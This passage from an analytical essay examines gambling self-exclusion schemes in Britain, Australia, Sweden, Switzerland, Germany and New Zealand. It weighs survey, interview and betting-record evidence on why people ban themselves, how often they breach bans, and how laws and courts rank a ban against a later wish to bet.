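This is weaker evidence than it looks that people stand by their requests, because the rules make cancelling hard. A person must first stay excluded for three months, discuss the decision with a counsellor, psychologist or doctor, and complete a statutory declaration. Some people who want to bet again may find this too much trouble, and others may go to illegal sites. Raising a deposit limit takes a few taps and a short wait, so it isn't surprising that people do it more often.

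After its minimum term, a GAMSTOP ban continues for up to seven more years unless the person asks to end it, according to SBC News (2025). By July 2022, 91 per cent of the 300,631 people who had ever registered were still on the register. Half of everyone who had registered chose five-year bans, none of which could have expired by then because the scheme began in 2018. The roughly 27,000 people who had left had therefore all chosen shorter bans, and they made up about 18 per cent of those who had done so.

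In Australia, a ban ends when its term ends. By June 2026, about 40,300 people had chosen a ban with an end date, and up to 25,270 of them (63 per cent) were off the register. The Australian and British schemes differ in age and in the ban lengths they offer, and some of the shorter British bans had not yet reached their minimum term. But the gap between their figures is large enough to suggest that many people accept whatever happens if they do nothing. Staying on the British register is therefore no better evidence of what someone wants than letting a ban lapse, as Anna did.

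Active renewal would be more informative. GAMSTOP has offered automatic renewal of its five-year ban since late 2024, and Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK* reports that more than half of five-year registrants were choosing it by the end of 2025. But they are asking for ten years before they have lived through the first five, and the earliest renewals won't take effect until late 2029. The choice shows how strongly people want a ban at the outset, which may differ from their view after several years without betting.

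Records are also poor evidence of who returns to gambling. The register doesn't record what a person does after her ban ends, and she may never bet again. Responsible Wagering Australia, which represents betting companies, complains that its members can't reopen a customer's old account after a ban, so they lose the data on her earlier gambling. The companies have a commercial interest in making it easy to return, but the point about data is reasonable. Heirene and colleagues cite a study of online poker players who took time-outs or bans and came back. On average, these players spent less time and money on poker than before, but the most heavily involved did not cut down.

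### What it can mean when someone uses no tool

Many customers who use no tool may have little to restrict. In Heirene and colleagues' sample, the median customer bet on 12 days in the year and lost about $66. Heirene and Wohl add that some people keep a mental budget or carry a fixed amount of cash, and that some of them manage well. Operators have no record of these precommitments.

Contentment is a less convincing explanation for not using limits or bans among people whose betting is harming them. Among regular online bettors experiencing harm, only 19 per cent reported setting a deposit limit and fewer than 10 per cent had self-excluded, according to the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *More than two thirds of regular online bettors experiencing harm*.

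Some gamblers may not know which tools are available. Bijker and colleagues estimate, based on just five surveys, that only 11 per cent of people who gamble have heard of self-exclusion. Customers of betting sites seem better informed. In an Australian survey that Heirene and colleagues cite, about 15 per cent didn't know about deposit limits and 34 per cent didn't know about time-outs. AIFS noted after September 2025 that no formal survey had measured awareness of Australia's national register.

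Many gamblers know about a tool but don't use it. Heirene and Wohl describe a survey of regular players at three Massachusetts casinos in which 73 per cent knew about a programme to support safer gambling, but fewer than 18 per cent had engaged with it. Many gamblers believe that limits are only for people with a problem, so setting a limit can feel like admitting to a problem. Heirene and Wohl compare this with former smokers who were proud of having quit without help and thought less of people who needed it. AIFS's *Consumer perspectives on online betting* found that some regular bettors considered the tools ineffective, or useful only after harm had occurred.

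A gambler who feels this stigma may have a strong second-order preference not to want to bet, but want to overcome the desire by willpower because a ban would feel like cheating. Her account would show many bets and no request for a ban, as if she had no such preference.

Naivety is even harder to detect. If a naive gambler and a contented one bet the same amounts and set no limit, their records are identical. Repeatedly setting a limit and then raising it might be a sign of naivety, but only among people who have tried a limit.

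Going by Bijker and colleagues' rates, people in the highest-risk category are about 29 times as likely to have self-excluded as people at low risk, so a ban is strong evidence of a gambling problem. The absence of a ban is only weak evidence against one, because 84.8 per cent of the highest-risk group had not self-excluded, compared with 99.5 per cent of the low-risk group. Learning that a gambler has no ban therefore lowers the odds that she is in the highest-risk group rather than the low-risk one by only about 15 per cent. The self-exclusion rate in the low-risk group is very uncertain and could be as high as 5.5 per cent. That would reduce the factor of 29 to about 3, but the absence of a ban would still be weak evidence.

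### Why the reason for a request is missing

A betting company's records show that Anna lost heavily at ten o'clock and that the site refused her login the next day, but not whether she spent the night thinking about her life or arguing with her partner. If she also had accounts with three other companies, each company sees only part of her gambling, so she may look like a moderate bettor to all four even if she bets heavily overall. The national register covers every company but doesn't record her bets.

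Combining the two sources would help a little. If she tried to cancel the ban as soon as the rules allowed, her request would look more like a passing reaction. A considered wish would be more plausible if she had tried a deposit limit, raised it twice and then asked for a six-month ban. But pressure from her partner could produce the same sequence, since a partner who found the bank statements might demand a limit first and a ban when the limit failed.

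## Surveys and interviews with people who banned themselves

Surveys and interviews can supply some of the reasons people ban themselves, which betting records lack. *Who uses self-exclusion to regulate problem gambling?* (Motka, Grüne and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 16 studies of self-excluders. Money problems were the main motive, followed by a feeling of losing control, then problems with partners, relatives or friends. Money and relationship problems were weaker motives for people who banned themselves online, who were also about ten years younger on average.

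"Money problems" could describe almost any of the explanations for Anna's ban, including a passing reaction to a loss or a quarrel over a bank statement. More detailed lists of reasons make it a little easier to tell these explanations apart.

### Reasons people give when they sign up

Two studies collected people's reasons for banning themselves at the time they requested the ban. Lischer and Schwarz (2018), in *Self-exclusion and imposed exclusion as strategies for reducing harm*, analysed interviews that managers at three Swiss casinos held with 8,170 self-excluders between 2006 and 2015. Hayer and Meyer (2010), in *Internet Self-Exclusion*, surveyed people who had just banned themselves from win2day, an Austrian gambling site, and received 259 usable responses. In both studies, people could give several reasons.

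| Reason | Swiss casinos | win2day | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost too much money | 46.7% | 51.7% | Money |
| As a preventive measure | 34.9% | 62.9% | Gambling the person expects to do later |
| Spent too much time gambling | 21.2% | 35.5% | Time |
| Lost control | 11.7% | 30.1% | A gap between what the person wants to do and does |
| Annoyed with the operator | Not on the list | 26.3% | The company |
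| Family or relationship problems | 4.0% | 14.7% | Other people |
| Family or friends asked | 4.0% | 4.6% | Other people's wishes |

Most of these reasons, such as having lost too much money, explain a first-order preference not to gamble but don't express a wish about one's own desires. "Lost control" comes closest to a second-order preference because it implies that the person gambled when part of her didn't want to, but people can say it without judging the urge itself.

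People who gave prevention as a reason seem to expect that they would otherwise gamble in a way they now oppose, which would make them sophisticated in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense. But Hayer and Meyer suspect that many meant preventing further damage, which people can want without predicting how they will gamble in the future.

Gambling for longer than planned is more common among self-excluders than the answers about control suggest. In Switzerland, 3,650 of the self-excluders also filled in an optional questionnaire, and 70.7 per cent of them said they often gambled for longer than planned. Even if everyone who skipped the questionnaire would have said no, that is 32 per cent of all the self-excluders, nearly three times the share who said they had lost control. Some may have been reluctant to tell a casino manager that they had lost control.

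Neither list let people say that they wished they didn't want to gamble, so the surveys can't show how many self-excluders have a second-order preference. Interviews are more useful here. For *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* (2025), Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had used Spelpaus, the Swedish register. One man said that "a part of me does not really want to say goodbye" to gambling, but that he wanted to keep it at a reasonable level. He thinks his desire to gamble should be smaller, and he now bets about 96 kronor a week.

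Self-excluders often want something less than complete abstinence. *Qualitative Experience of Self-Exclusion Programs* (Devault-Tousignant, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) reviewed six interview and focus-group studies. In two, self-excluders mainly wanted to stop gambling altogether, while in a study of online gamblers most wanted to stay within their limits. Among self-excluders from the gambling site win2day, 24 per cent wanted to give up all gambling, 22 per cent only online gambling, and 13 per cent only gambling on that site.

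Other people banned themselves for practical reasons, which are weak evidence of their own desires. One of the Swedish interviewees wanted a debt settlement and said the application had failed because they did not have a year-long ban. Another, who had a gambling problem herself, used the register partly to stop a relative from gambling on her accounts. In Switzerland, some people may have asked for a ban because they expected the casino to impose one anyway.

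Debt can also be a reason to self-exclude for people who don't currently have a gambling problem. *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?* surveyed the Swedish population soon after the register opened. Among people without current gambling problems, those who had self-excluded were much more likely than the others to feel over-indebted. Some may be former problem gamblers who are still paying off old losses and want to make sure they don't start again.

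Few people said they had banned themselves because their family asked. This probably understates families' influence, because a partner can affect a decision without making a request. Ten of the 15 Swedish interviewees said their gambling had greatly harmed people close to them, and some had discussed the ban with relatives first.

### Annoyance with an operator

The win2day survey is the original source of the finding that 26.3 per cent of one sample (68 of 259 people) banned themselves because they were annoyed with an operator. Respondents could give several reasons, so annoyance may not have been the main reason for any of them. The 259 were only 3.1 per cent of the 8,237 people who banned themselves from the site during the study.

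Hayer and Meyer suggest that some annoyed customers were on a losing streak, blamed it on rigged software and wanted to punish the company. If so, annoyance may often have been another reaction to losing.

A larger study found a similar share. The French poker site Winamax asks self-excluders for a reason. *Description and assessment of trustability of motives for self-exclusion* (Luquiens, Vendryes and colleagues, 2018) covers the 1,996 people who gave one for their first ban. Of these, 543 (27 per cent) chose a commercial reason, such as disliking the software or the loyalty scheme. The other 1,453 said that poker cost them too much, that they had trouble controlling themselves or that they no longer wanted to play online.

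Luquiens and colleagues found no significant differences in how the two groups had gambled in the month before the ban, after adjusting for other factors. They also trained four machine-learning models to predict a player's group from a playing session. The best scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers conclude that stated motives are uninformative and could mislead.

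The study shows that customers' motives for excluding themselves can't be inferred from their betting. That is a good reason not to use the stated motive to decide who needs help, but it is weaker evidence that the annoyed customers were hiding a gambling problem. Two people can lose the same amount at poker when only one of them is fed up with the software, so the study can't show which stated motives were false.

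Both studies concern bans from a single site, so annoyance is probably a rarer motive among people who, like Anna, use a national register.

### Quick decisions and slow ones

Gamblers who excluded themselves from win2day usually did so with little deliberation. Asked to rate their decision from 0 ("very spontaneous") to 10 ("after much consideration"), they gave an average answer of 2.8. This fits the tendency, described earlier, for gamblers to switch tools on after losses.

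People who have to register in person seem to take longer to sign up. *Multi-Venue Self-Exclusion for Gambling Disorders* (Pickering, Blaszczynski and Gainsbury, 2018) describes a study of 60 self-excluders in the Australian state of Victoria. More than half had waited at least a month after hearing about the scheme. The main obstacles were wanting to keep gambling and having to admit that they needed outside help.

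The contrast makes sense because a ban from win2day took only a few clicks. It suggests that an online request is more likely to be a passing reaction than one made at a casino desk. But people can also request an online ban after a long period of doubt, and 27 per cent of the win2day respondents had self-excluded before.

### How many people gamble during a ban

*A Systematic Review of Land-Based Self-Exclusion Programs* (Kotter, Kräplin and colleagues, 2018) covered 19 studies of bans from physical venues and found breach rates from 8 to 59 per cent. Rates would be expected to vary with the study's follow-up period and the venue's door checks, so an average wouldn't mean much.

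Gambling elsewhere is even more common. Pickering and colleagues cite studies in which 70 to 80 per cent of self-excluders gambled at places their ban didn't cover. Only the first two rows of the table below count breaches in the strict sense.

| Scheme | Who answered | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue bans, Kotter and colleagues | Self-excluders in the reviewed studies | Breaches | 8–59% |
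| Australian ban from up to 35 venues, Pickering and colleagues | 44 self-excluders | Gambling at a venue on the person's own list | Just over a third |
| Swiss national casino ban, Lischer and Schwarz | 613 people whose bans casinos later lifted | Gambling elsewhere, mostly in casinos abroad | 88% |
| Swedish national ban, 2020 survey | 65 self-excluders | Any gambling, including exempt games | 38% |
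| Swedish national ban, 2022 survey | 133 self-excluders | Any gambling, including exempt games | 49% |

The Swiss figure is high partly because it includes only people who applied to return to a casino. People who had lost interest in gambling had no reason to apply.

The Swedish figures come from two surveys of a market research company's online panel. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) surveyed people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) repeated the questions with people who had gambled at least once.

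Licensed Swedish companies check the register at every login, so most of this gambling must have taken place outside the scheme. In 2020, 36 per cent of those who had gambled during a ban mentioned lottery tickets bought in person, which the ban doesn't cover. In 2022, 40 of the 65 who had gambled mentioned online casino games, probably played on foreign sites without a Swedish licence. Håkansson and Komzia report this as 82 per cent rather than 62, apparently because they left out 16 people who named no game. In a separate survey by the Swedish Gambling Authority, 25 per cent said they had used unlicensed operators while self-excluded.

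It isn't clear that gambling during bans became more common between the two surveys. The questions covered the whole time since the register opened, 16 months in the first survey and 40 in the second, so people in the second had had more time to gamble. The self-excluders in the second survey also had more severe problems, with 80 per cent scoring as moderate-risk or problem gamblers, compared with 69 per cent in the first. And with so few self-excluders in each survey, a gap of 11 points could easily be chance.

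### Weak wishes and expected lapses

A breach might show that the person's wish for the ban was weak, or it might be exactly what she feared when she asked for it. The two explanations lead to different expectations about who breaches, when, and what they do next.

In the 2022 survey, 89 per cent of self-excluders who had gambled during a ban were moderate-risk or problem gamblers, compared with 69 per cent of those who had not. If people breached bans because they only weakly wanted to stop, those with mild problems and little reason to stop should have breached most. The result favours the explanation that people who breached were fighting a stronger urge, although the comparison is partly circular, since gambling during a ban can itself raise a person's problem-gambling score.

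The reasons people gave for breaching support the same conclusion. In Pickering and colleagues' study, the main reason was a failure to cope with negative emotions, which doesn't sound like a calm change of mind. The main reason for complying was fear of embarrassment if caught, so compliance isn't pure evidence of a strong wish to stay away. With only 44 respondents, about 15 of whom had breached, these findings are suggestive at best.

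People's behavior after a first ban is harder to interpret. On Winamax, bans last from a day to three years and then end automatically. Of the 1,996 players, 1,368 returned to poker on the site, half of them within about a month. Of those who returned, 822 banned themselves again. In Sweden, 11 of the 15 interviewees had used the register more than once. Repeating a ban suggests that the first request wasn't a whim, but a person could also have the same whim after every bad month, and the Winamax players had lost more in the month before their second ban than before their first.

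The second explanation can become impossible to disprove. If researchers take keeping to a ban as evidence that the wish was strong, and breaking it as evidence of how much the person needed the ban, then nothing she does can count against the wish. To test the explanation fairly, they have to decide in advance what would count against it. A reasonable example would be someone who gambles during the ban in a calm mood, doesn't regret it and then takes the trouble to have the ban lifted.

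Some of the Swiss gamblers nearly fit this description. A Swiss ban has no end date. To have it lifted, a person must wait at least a year, prove that her finances are sound and attend an interview with a casino official and an addiction counsellor. Lischer and Schwarz examined the forms of 1,005 people whose bans were lifted, 89 per cent of whom had banned themselves. The most common reasons for wanting the ban lifted were wanting to visit a casino again (42 per cent) and social occasions (39 per cent). About 17 per cent felt that the ban restricted their personal freedom and wanted to decide for themselves.

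An application that takes this much paperwork is probably as carefully considered as the original request, and often more so. The wish to decide for oneself concerns who controls one's choices more than gambling, so it can conflict with a wish to be protected from an urge even in someone who no longer feels the urge.

Casinos across Switzerland lift only about 10 per cent of bans, but the share of self-excluders who at some point wanted their ban lifted could be well above that. Over the ten years, the three casinos issued 8,170 voluntary bans and received 3,670 applications to lift a ban, of which only 1,064 succeeded. The applications don't give an exact share, because some came from people whom a casino had excluded against their will, and some people may have applied twice.

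### What people think of their bans later

People who talk to researchers about their bans mostly approve of them. Several of the Swedish interviewees described relief. One said he no longer had to think about gambling at all and could relax because "you have given away the control to something else". Such relief is what Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts for someone who finds temptation tiring to resist, and would be hard to explain if he only wanted to save money. Others reported better relations with their families, more exercise or a chance to think about their problem.

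They mainly complained that the ban was too weak. They wanted it to cover foreign sites and to last longer than 12 months. At the time, a 12-month ban already continued past the year until the person cancelled it. A longer minimum would therefore have given them more protection only if they tried to cancel, which suggests that they wanted less freedom to do so.

Several also wanted a slower return to gambling. One man proposed a notice period of one to three months after a request to end the ban. Another thought someone should ask the person again after a wait, because the urge might pass. Both wanted a cooling-off period, which a naive gambler would see no need for.

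German gamblers were more divided about how long a ban should last. In *‘We are not the ones to blame’*, Kraus, Bickl and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people with gambling problems, nine of whom had an active ban. Two of them, whom the researchers call Carl and Rainer, first argued for a one-year ban, because more people would accept it, and then for one without limit. Rainer said he was always "very radical" in the phases when he wanted to stop, and that he might then have chosen a lifelong ban. Carl wanted a lifelong ban but also thought there should be some way to reverse it eventually.

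Rainer's remark suggests that some people choose the longest ban in the heat of the moment. The interviewees proposed a compromise in which a ban continues until the person actively ends it, with realistic hurdles such as proof of treatment. They disliked the existing German rules partly because they saw no realistic way to end a ban.

Clear regret is rare in these studies. The closest example is the Swiss gamblers' complaint about their freedom. But the studies mostly recruited through gambling support services, social media or the schemes themselves, and people who thought their ban was a mistake would have little reason to answer an advertisement for people with experience of self-exclusion.

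### Changes in gambling and wellbeing

Gambling problems usually ease after a ban. In the studies that Kotter and colleagues reviewed, 61 to 95 per cent of self-excluders met the criteria for pathological gambling beforehand, and 13 to 26 per cent did afterwards. Quality of life and some other aspects of mental health improved too. Abstinence rates ranged from 13 to 81 per cent. Many people therefore improved without stopping completely.

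The win2day survey followed 20 people for a year. At the start, 80 per cent gave at least one worrying answer on a two-question test for problem gambling. This fell to 5 per cent after six months, then rose to 30 per cent after a year. Part of the fall may come from a change in wording. The first survey asked whether people had ever had these problems online. Anyone who truthfully answered yes would have to answer yes again later, so the later surveys presumably asked about a shorter period.

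The same 20 people also rated, from 0 to 10, how important it was to them to stop or stay away from online gambling. The average fell from 8.0 on the day of the ban to 5.3 a month later and 5.2 after a year. Hayer and Meyer think that relief set in quickly and made the ban seem less pressing, but the wish to stop may also have faded. If Anna's ratings fell this way, it would be hard to tell which explanation applied to her.

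Improvement after a ban doesn't prove that the ban caused it, because people tend to ask for help at their worst moment and many would have gambled less the next month anyway. Researchers in Queensland tried to allow for this by comparing 53 self-excluders with 33 gamblers who had received counselling but had not banned themselves. A year later, the self-excluders' average monthly spending had fallen from $2,361 to $407, and their scores for gambling urges had halved. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in urges, debt or problem severity. The one difference was that the self-excluders were more likely to have given up the form of gambling that caused them most trouble.

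The ban's effect is even harder to isolate because 34 of the 53 self-excluders had also received counselling. The samples were so small that the researchers could have missed a real advantage for either group.

Improvement after a ban doesn't prove that the person wanted it, either. Lischer and Schwarz describe a German study that compared people who had excluded themselves with people whom casinos had excluded against their will. Both groups had similar rates of abstinence and similar reductions in gambling. If an involuntary ban has the same result, better health afterwards is evidence that gambling less is good for people, but it is little evidence of what they wanted at the start.

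### How far later approval supports the original request

If Anna says a year after registering that she is glad she did, that is some evidence that her wish was stable. She is no longer reacting to the loss that prompted the request, and she now knows the ban's drawbacks, which she could only guess at before. If she had acted in a temper, she would be more likely to remember the ban as a nuisance.

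A gambler's approval of her own ban is weaker evidence of her preferences if people often approve of bans they never wanted. In the seven-day trial by Caillon (2019), most participants described a randomly assigned ban as a positive experience, yet none extended it. People therefore seem to approve of bans fairly readily, at least short ones. Those who banned themselves may also defend the decision because they made it, or credit the ban with an improvement that came from counselling or from the end of a bad period.

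An even bigger problem is that the few people who answer may not represent everyone who banned themselves. Of the 1,724 people in the scheme that Pickering and colleagues studied, 656 were willing to hear from researchers and 44 completed the survey. Of the 8,237 people who banned themselves on win2day, 259 gave usable answers and only 20 (about one in 400) were still answering a year later.

Hayer and Meyer found no significant differences in age, sex, length of ban or gambling problems between those who answered the first follow-up and those who dropped out. But they compared only 29 people with the rest, and they could not compare how the two groups later felt about their bans. People may have dropped out because they resented the ban, or because they had stopped gambling and wanted to forget about it, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

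## How laws and courts rank the ban against the bet

Without waiting for better surveys, legislators and regulators have to tell betting companies whether to refuse Anna in week three, how long to keep refusing her, and what she must do before she can bet again.

Self-exclusion schemes differ a lot in how they rank the ban against the bet. The table compares five of them, using Gamstop's *Terms of Use* (last updated in May 2026), the Swedish Gambling Authority's FAQ, the German gambling treaty (Gesetze Bayern's *GlüStV 2021*), ACMA's page on the Australian register, and the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Exclusion Order (Problem Gamblers) Guidelines*.

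| Scheme | Shortest self-exclusion | Can the gambler end it early? | What ending it takes | If the gambler does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, online | Six months | No | A phone call after the minimum term, then at least 24 hours | It continues for up to seven more years |
| Sweden | Ten days | No | For an open-ended ban, logging in after at least 12 months | Fixed terms lapse; open-ended bans continue |
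| Germany | Three months | No | A written application after the minimum term, then at least a week | It never ends |
| Australia, online and phone betting | Three months | Yes, normally after three months | To end it early, a statutory declaration about professional advice, then seven days | It lapses |
| New Zealand, casinos and gaming-machine venues | No legal minimum; the maximum is two years | No | Nothing by law, though some venues set conditions | It lapses |

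Under all five schemes, the ban beats a first-time registrant who changes her mind the next day. After that they diverge.

German law extends bans beyond the period people ask for. If Anna asked for a six-month ban, the treaty would keep it in place until she applied in writing to end it. Gamstop, the British scheme, works in much the same way for up to seven years. Anna asked for neither extension, so respect for her request can't fully justify these rules. A defender could reply that everyone who registers with Gamstop accepts terms that describe the continuation, though someone who has just lost heavily may not read them closely.

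Swedish law errs in the other direction by letting people bind themselves for at most 12 months. The Swedish Gambling Authority says it could offer a lifetime ban only if the law changed.

The length of a ban is also a poor guide to how hard it is to undo. For a first-time registrant, an Australian lifetime ban is hard to undo for three months and easier afterwards, while a British five-year ban is hard to undo for all five years. A British ban with automatic renewal is harder still, because a person can switch off the renewal only in the last six months of each five-year term. Anyone who misses that window stays banned for another five years, up to a total of 25.

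### What a gambler must show to return

British operators don't have to judge whether a customer returning from self-exclusion is fit to gamble. According to section 3.5.4 of the Gambling Commission's licensing code, the phone call with the customer serves only to check that she has considered her decision and to explain the one-day wait. Since 2021, gamblers in Germany have also been able to get a ban lifted without further assessment (Quack, 2024). Quack asks whether this protects people with gambling problems well enough against relapse.

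Swiss casinos, by contrast, require an interview and proof of sound finances before readmitting a gambler. This tests whether returning is prudent, whereas the British and German rules test whether the wish to return persists. A gambler whose urge to bet lasts for months would pass the British test, but one who is in debt would fail the Swiss test even if they calmly wanted just one night out.

Australia's rules for ending a ban early fall in between. A gambler must take professional advice first, but only has to declare that she has done so. Harm-reduction groups told Eccles (2025), for his *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop*, that the process had become too easy, especially since people could make the declaration online. He recommended that the government consider asking for more substantial evidence.

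He also reports that the cancellation rate, though only about 2 per cent, was higher than the register's operator expected, and that people with longer bans were more likely to cancel. The link with ban length fits the suspicion that some people choose a lifetime ban impulsively, but it is partly due to the rules, since first-time registrants can't cancel a three-month ban early, while people with a lifetime ban have decades in which to cancel.

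In Australia, people who have been on the register before can cancel a new ban at any time, without the three-month minimum. This rule is hard to defend because repeated bans are some of the better evidence that a person's conflict over gambling keeps coming back. Eccles recommended applying the minimum to everyone.

Australians can also name up to five support people, whom the register notifies if the gambler tries to cancel. These people can argue for the earlier request, but the gambler still makes the final decision. Only about one in ten active users has named anyone. People who cancelled early were less likely to have named someone, though those who do may be more determined to begin with.

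### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

Most of these rules let a gambler restrict her gambling faster than she can loosen the restriction. Anna can ban herself at once but must wait to return, and she can lower a deposit limit immediately but must wait a day to raise it.

According to the Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation* response, a one-day wait before a limit increase allows time for reflection and may prevent impulsive decisions, while a much longer wait might lead customers to avoid limits or remove them completely. Some respondents had pointed out that customers could get around the wait by replacing a limit with a looser one covering a different period. Since 31 October 2025, operators have had to treat such a replacement, and the removal of a limit, as an increase.

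One could read the asymmetry as a claim that the cautious request expresses what the person really wants. It doesn't need so strong an assumption. Suppose a share *p* of requests to loosen a limit are passing impulses that a day's wait would stop. Letting one through costs the gambler *H*, and delaying a considered request costs her *W* in lost enjoyment. The wait does more good than harm if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

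If *W* is £5 and *H* is £100, the wait is worthwhile when more than about one request in 21 is an impulse. A regulator could therefore require the wait even if it thinks nearly everyone who raises a limit means it.

A six-month lock is harder to justify. At £5 a day, it costs a person about £900 if she has sincerely changed her mind. If an impulsive return would still cost only £100, the lock would be justified only if more than 90 per cent of requests to return were impulsive. If an impulsive return would cost £5,000, that threshold falls to about 15 per cent. Long locks therefore make most sense for people whom gambling harms badly, which describes many self-excluders but not all.

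After a cooling-off period, the gambler's later request takes effect if they repeat it or don't withdraw it, so the wait favours the preference that lasts. During a minimum term, gamblers who ask to return are refused no matter how long they have wanted to, even if they have wanted to every day for five months.

In Germany, according to Gesetze Bayern, an application to end a self-ban takes effect after a week at the earliest, but one to end a third-party ban takes at least a month. If a ban got its force from the gambler's own decision, one might expect the self-ban to be harder to leave. The treaty also requires the authority to tell any relative who reported the gambler about the application and the option of requesting a new ban. The longer wait gives the relative time to request one.

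Britain's newer deposit-limit rules also favour restraint. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* sets out the wording in force since 30 September 2026. The stricter of two overlapping limits always applies, so a customer who sets £10 a day and £100 a week can deposit only £70 in a week. Operators must present setting a limit as the default choice, and customers type their own figure into a blank box. The Behavioural Insights Team found that suggested amounts affected the limits people chose, so the blank box should reduce that influence.

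The rules still have a gap because the Gambling Commission now requires deposit limits to run over fixed periods rather than rolling ones. A customer with a £100 weekly limit can deposit £100 on the last evening of one week and another £100 the next morning, with no cooling-off period in between.

New Zealand has copied the basic asymmetry for its new online casinos. The *Online Casino Gambling Regulations 2026* require operators to wait at least 24 hours before raising or removing a limit.

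### When a banned person bets

In Britain, the Gambling Commission's penalties fall on operators. Under its provision *3.5.3*, a company that doesn't take all reasonable steps to refuse self-excluded customers risks a financial penalty, the loss of its licence or prosecution. The rules on how long bans last and how they end are only good practice, so a company may depart from them if it can justify its alternative.

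Gamblers who register with Gamstop make a promise too. They agree not to log in to their accounts, open new ones or otherwise try to get round the ban, so Anna's attempt in week three would break the terms she accepted. The same terms say that the ban is not meant to replace willpower, even though people register because their willpower has failed.

New Zealand makes it an offence for an excluded person to enter the gambling area, so the state may punish someone for acting against her own earlier request. The Department of Internal Affairs puts the fine at $500, while Gambling Helpline Aotearoa's *Consumer Information* gives a maximum of $2,000 for the gambler and $10,000 for the operator.

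Withholding winnings, as British casinos do under SENSE, is a milder deterrent, but it gives the casino a reason to overlook banned players. A casino that keeps a banned player's losses and never pays her winnings can only gain from failing to notice her, unless the regulator finds out. If the casino returned her stake and paid no winnings, neither side could gain from the bet.

These consequences apply only to gambling that a scheme covers. In the United States, coverage depends largely on who licenses the operator. *Self-exclusion from gambling* (Kraus, Loy and colleagues, 2022) describes a central register that covered the three casinos in Massachusetts. Prediction markets such as Kalshi sell contracts that pay out if, say, a particular team wins, and they operate under federal derivatives regulation. In 2025, state self-exclusion lists generally didn't bind these markets, so a gambler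 on a state list could stake money on a match there without breaking her ban. Kalshi did offer its own self-exclusion option, and several states were arguing in court that its sports contracts were bets that needed a state licence.

### Who bears the losses

If an operator fails to enforce a ban, a court may have to decide who bears the gambler's losses. In *Calvert v William Hill*, an English case from 2008, a greyhound trainer asked the bookmaker to bar him from telephone betting for six months. Staff agreed but didn't enforce the ban, and he lost about £2 million.

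The High Court found that bookmakers have no general duty to protect problem gamblers from themselves. But it also found that William Hill had taken on a duty to exclude this customer from its telephone betting when it agreed to the ban, and had broken that duty. The customer still received nothing, because the judge concluded that he would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

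The court therefore ranked the ban above the bet in principle, but it denied the gambler compensation because he would have gambled the money away elsewhere. That reasoning may be harder to repeat now that one self-exclusion request covers every licensed online company in Britain. A bookmaker that let a customer bet despite a national ban would have to argue that he would have lost the money in a betting shop or on an unlicensed site.

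In the Australian case *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a man who had lost $20.5 million at baccarat argued that Crown had exploited his inability to resist gambling. He had excluded himself from the casino in the 1990s, but Crown later readmitted him and courted him with gifts and flights. The High Court rejected his argument, holding that he could make rational decisions in his own interests, including decisions to stay away from gambling for a time, and that Crown had not knowingly taken advantage of a special weakness.

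The gambler's own ban was no longer in force, so the court was not choosing between a current self-exclusion request and a bet. But its reasoning is a problem for people who struggle to stop, because it treats any period in which they stay away as evidence that they were free to stay away the rest of the time.

German judges have been more willing to side with the ban. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice held that a casino that grants a self-ban takes on a contractual duty to protect the gambler from losses there, and may have to compensate him if it lets him play. The court described a self-ban as critical self-knowledge from a phase when the gambler is capable of such a judgement (quoted in Rock, 2025, *Play by the rules*).

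On this view, the ban takes priority because the gambler was thinking clearly when he asked for it, not just because he asked first. That may be true of many gamblers, but it is an assumption. People who banned themselves from win2day usually reported giving the decision little thought.

### Bans without consent

In New Zealand, a ban that a gambler refuses has almost as much force as one she requests, which suggests that respect for her decision is not the only reason for enforcing bans. SkyCity, which runs casinos there, invites a customer it is worried about to a meeting and offers to let her exclude herself. If she declines, it excludes her for two years. Long argues that this threat makes the "self" in self-exclusion largely irrelevant.

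The procedure also affects what New Zealand's records can show. Someone who accepts self-exclusion at such a meeting may want it, or may see that refusing would change nothing. The Department of Internal Affairs says that even people who come forward unprompted have to identify themselves as problem gamblers, so the procedure doesn't fit someone who only wants to save for a flat.

The New Zealand Gambling Commission's *SkyCity Auckland Exclusion Audit Report 2025* found that staff largely followed the practice of excluding suspected problem gamblers who refused to exclude themselves. But it found that some paperwork could mislead customers about the conditions for returning. SkyCity tells customers that they remain excluded until they meet its conditions, while the department's guidelines say that such conditions aren't enforceable under the Gambling Act.

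Families in New Zealand can't order a ban, though they can prompt one. A venue that hears from a worried relative should assess the gambler's behaviour and approach her if it suggests harm. The venue may then exclude her if it has reasonable grounds. The new online casinos must exclude a customer from all their platforms for up to two years if they still have grounds for concern after giving her information about help, according to the consultancy Senet's page *New Zealand's Online Casino Gambling Regulations*.

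Germany's treaty lists broader grounds for a ban. Operators must ban anyone they know or have reason to assume is at risk of addiction, over-indebted, behind on their financial obligations or staking sums out of proportion to their income or wealth. The gambler has a right to respond first, and the operator must record her response, but she can't veto the ban. Operators may not encourage any banned person to apply for readmission or offer her bonuses once she returns, according to an information sheet from pzvs.berlin (2025). In Australia, by contrast, Eccles reports that one company legally emailed promotions to about 170 customers shortly after their bans had ended.

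Legislators have reasons for these choices that have little to do with any gambler's wishes, such as reducing debt and family harm, keeping registration simple and, in some places, protecting tax revenue. Kraus and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions and concluded that the reach and enforcement of self-exclusion apparently vary with how each government weighs gambling problems against gambling income. Any ranking of the ban against the bet also rests on a value judgement about whether the person is better off not gambling.

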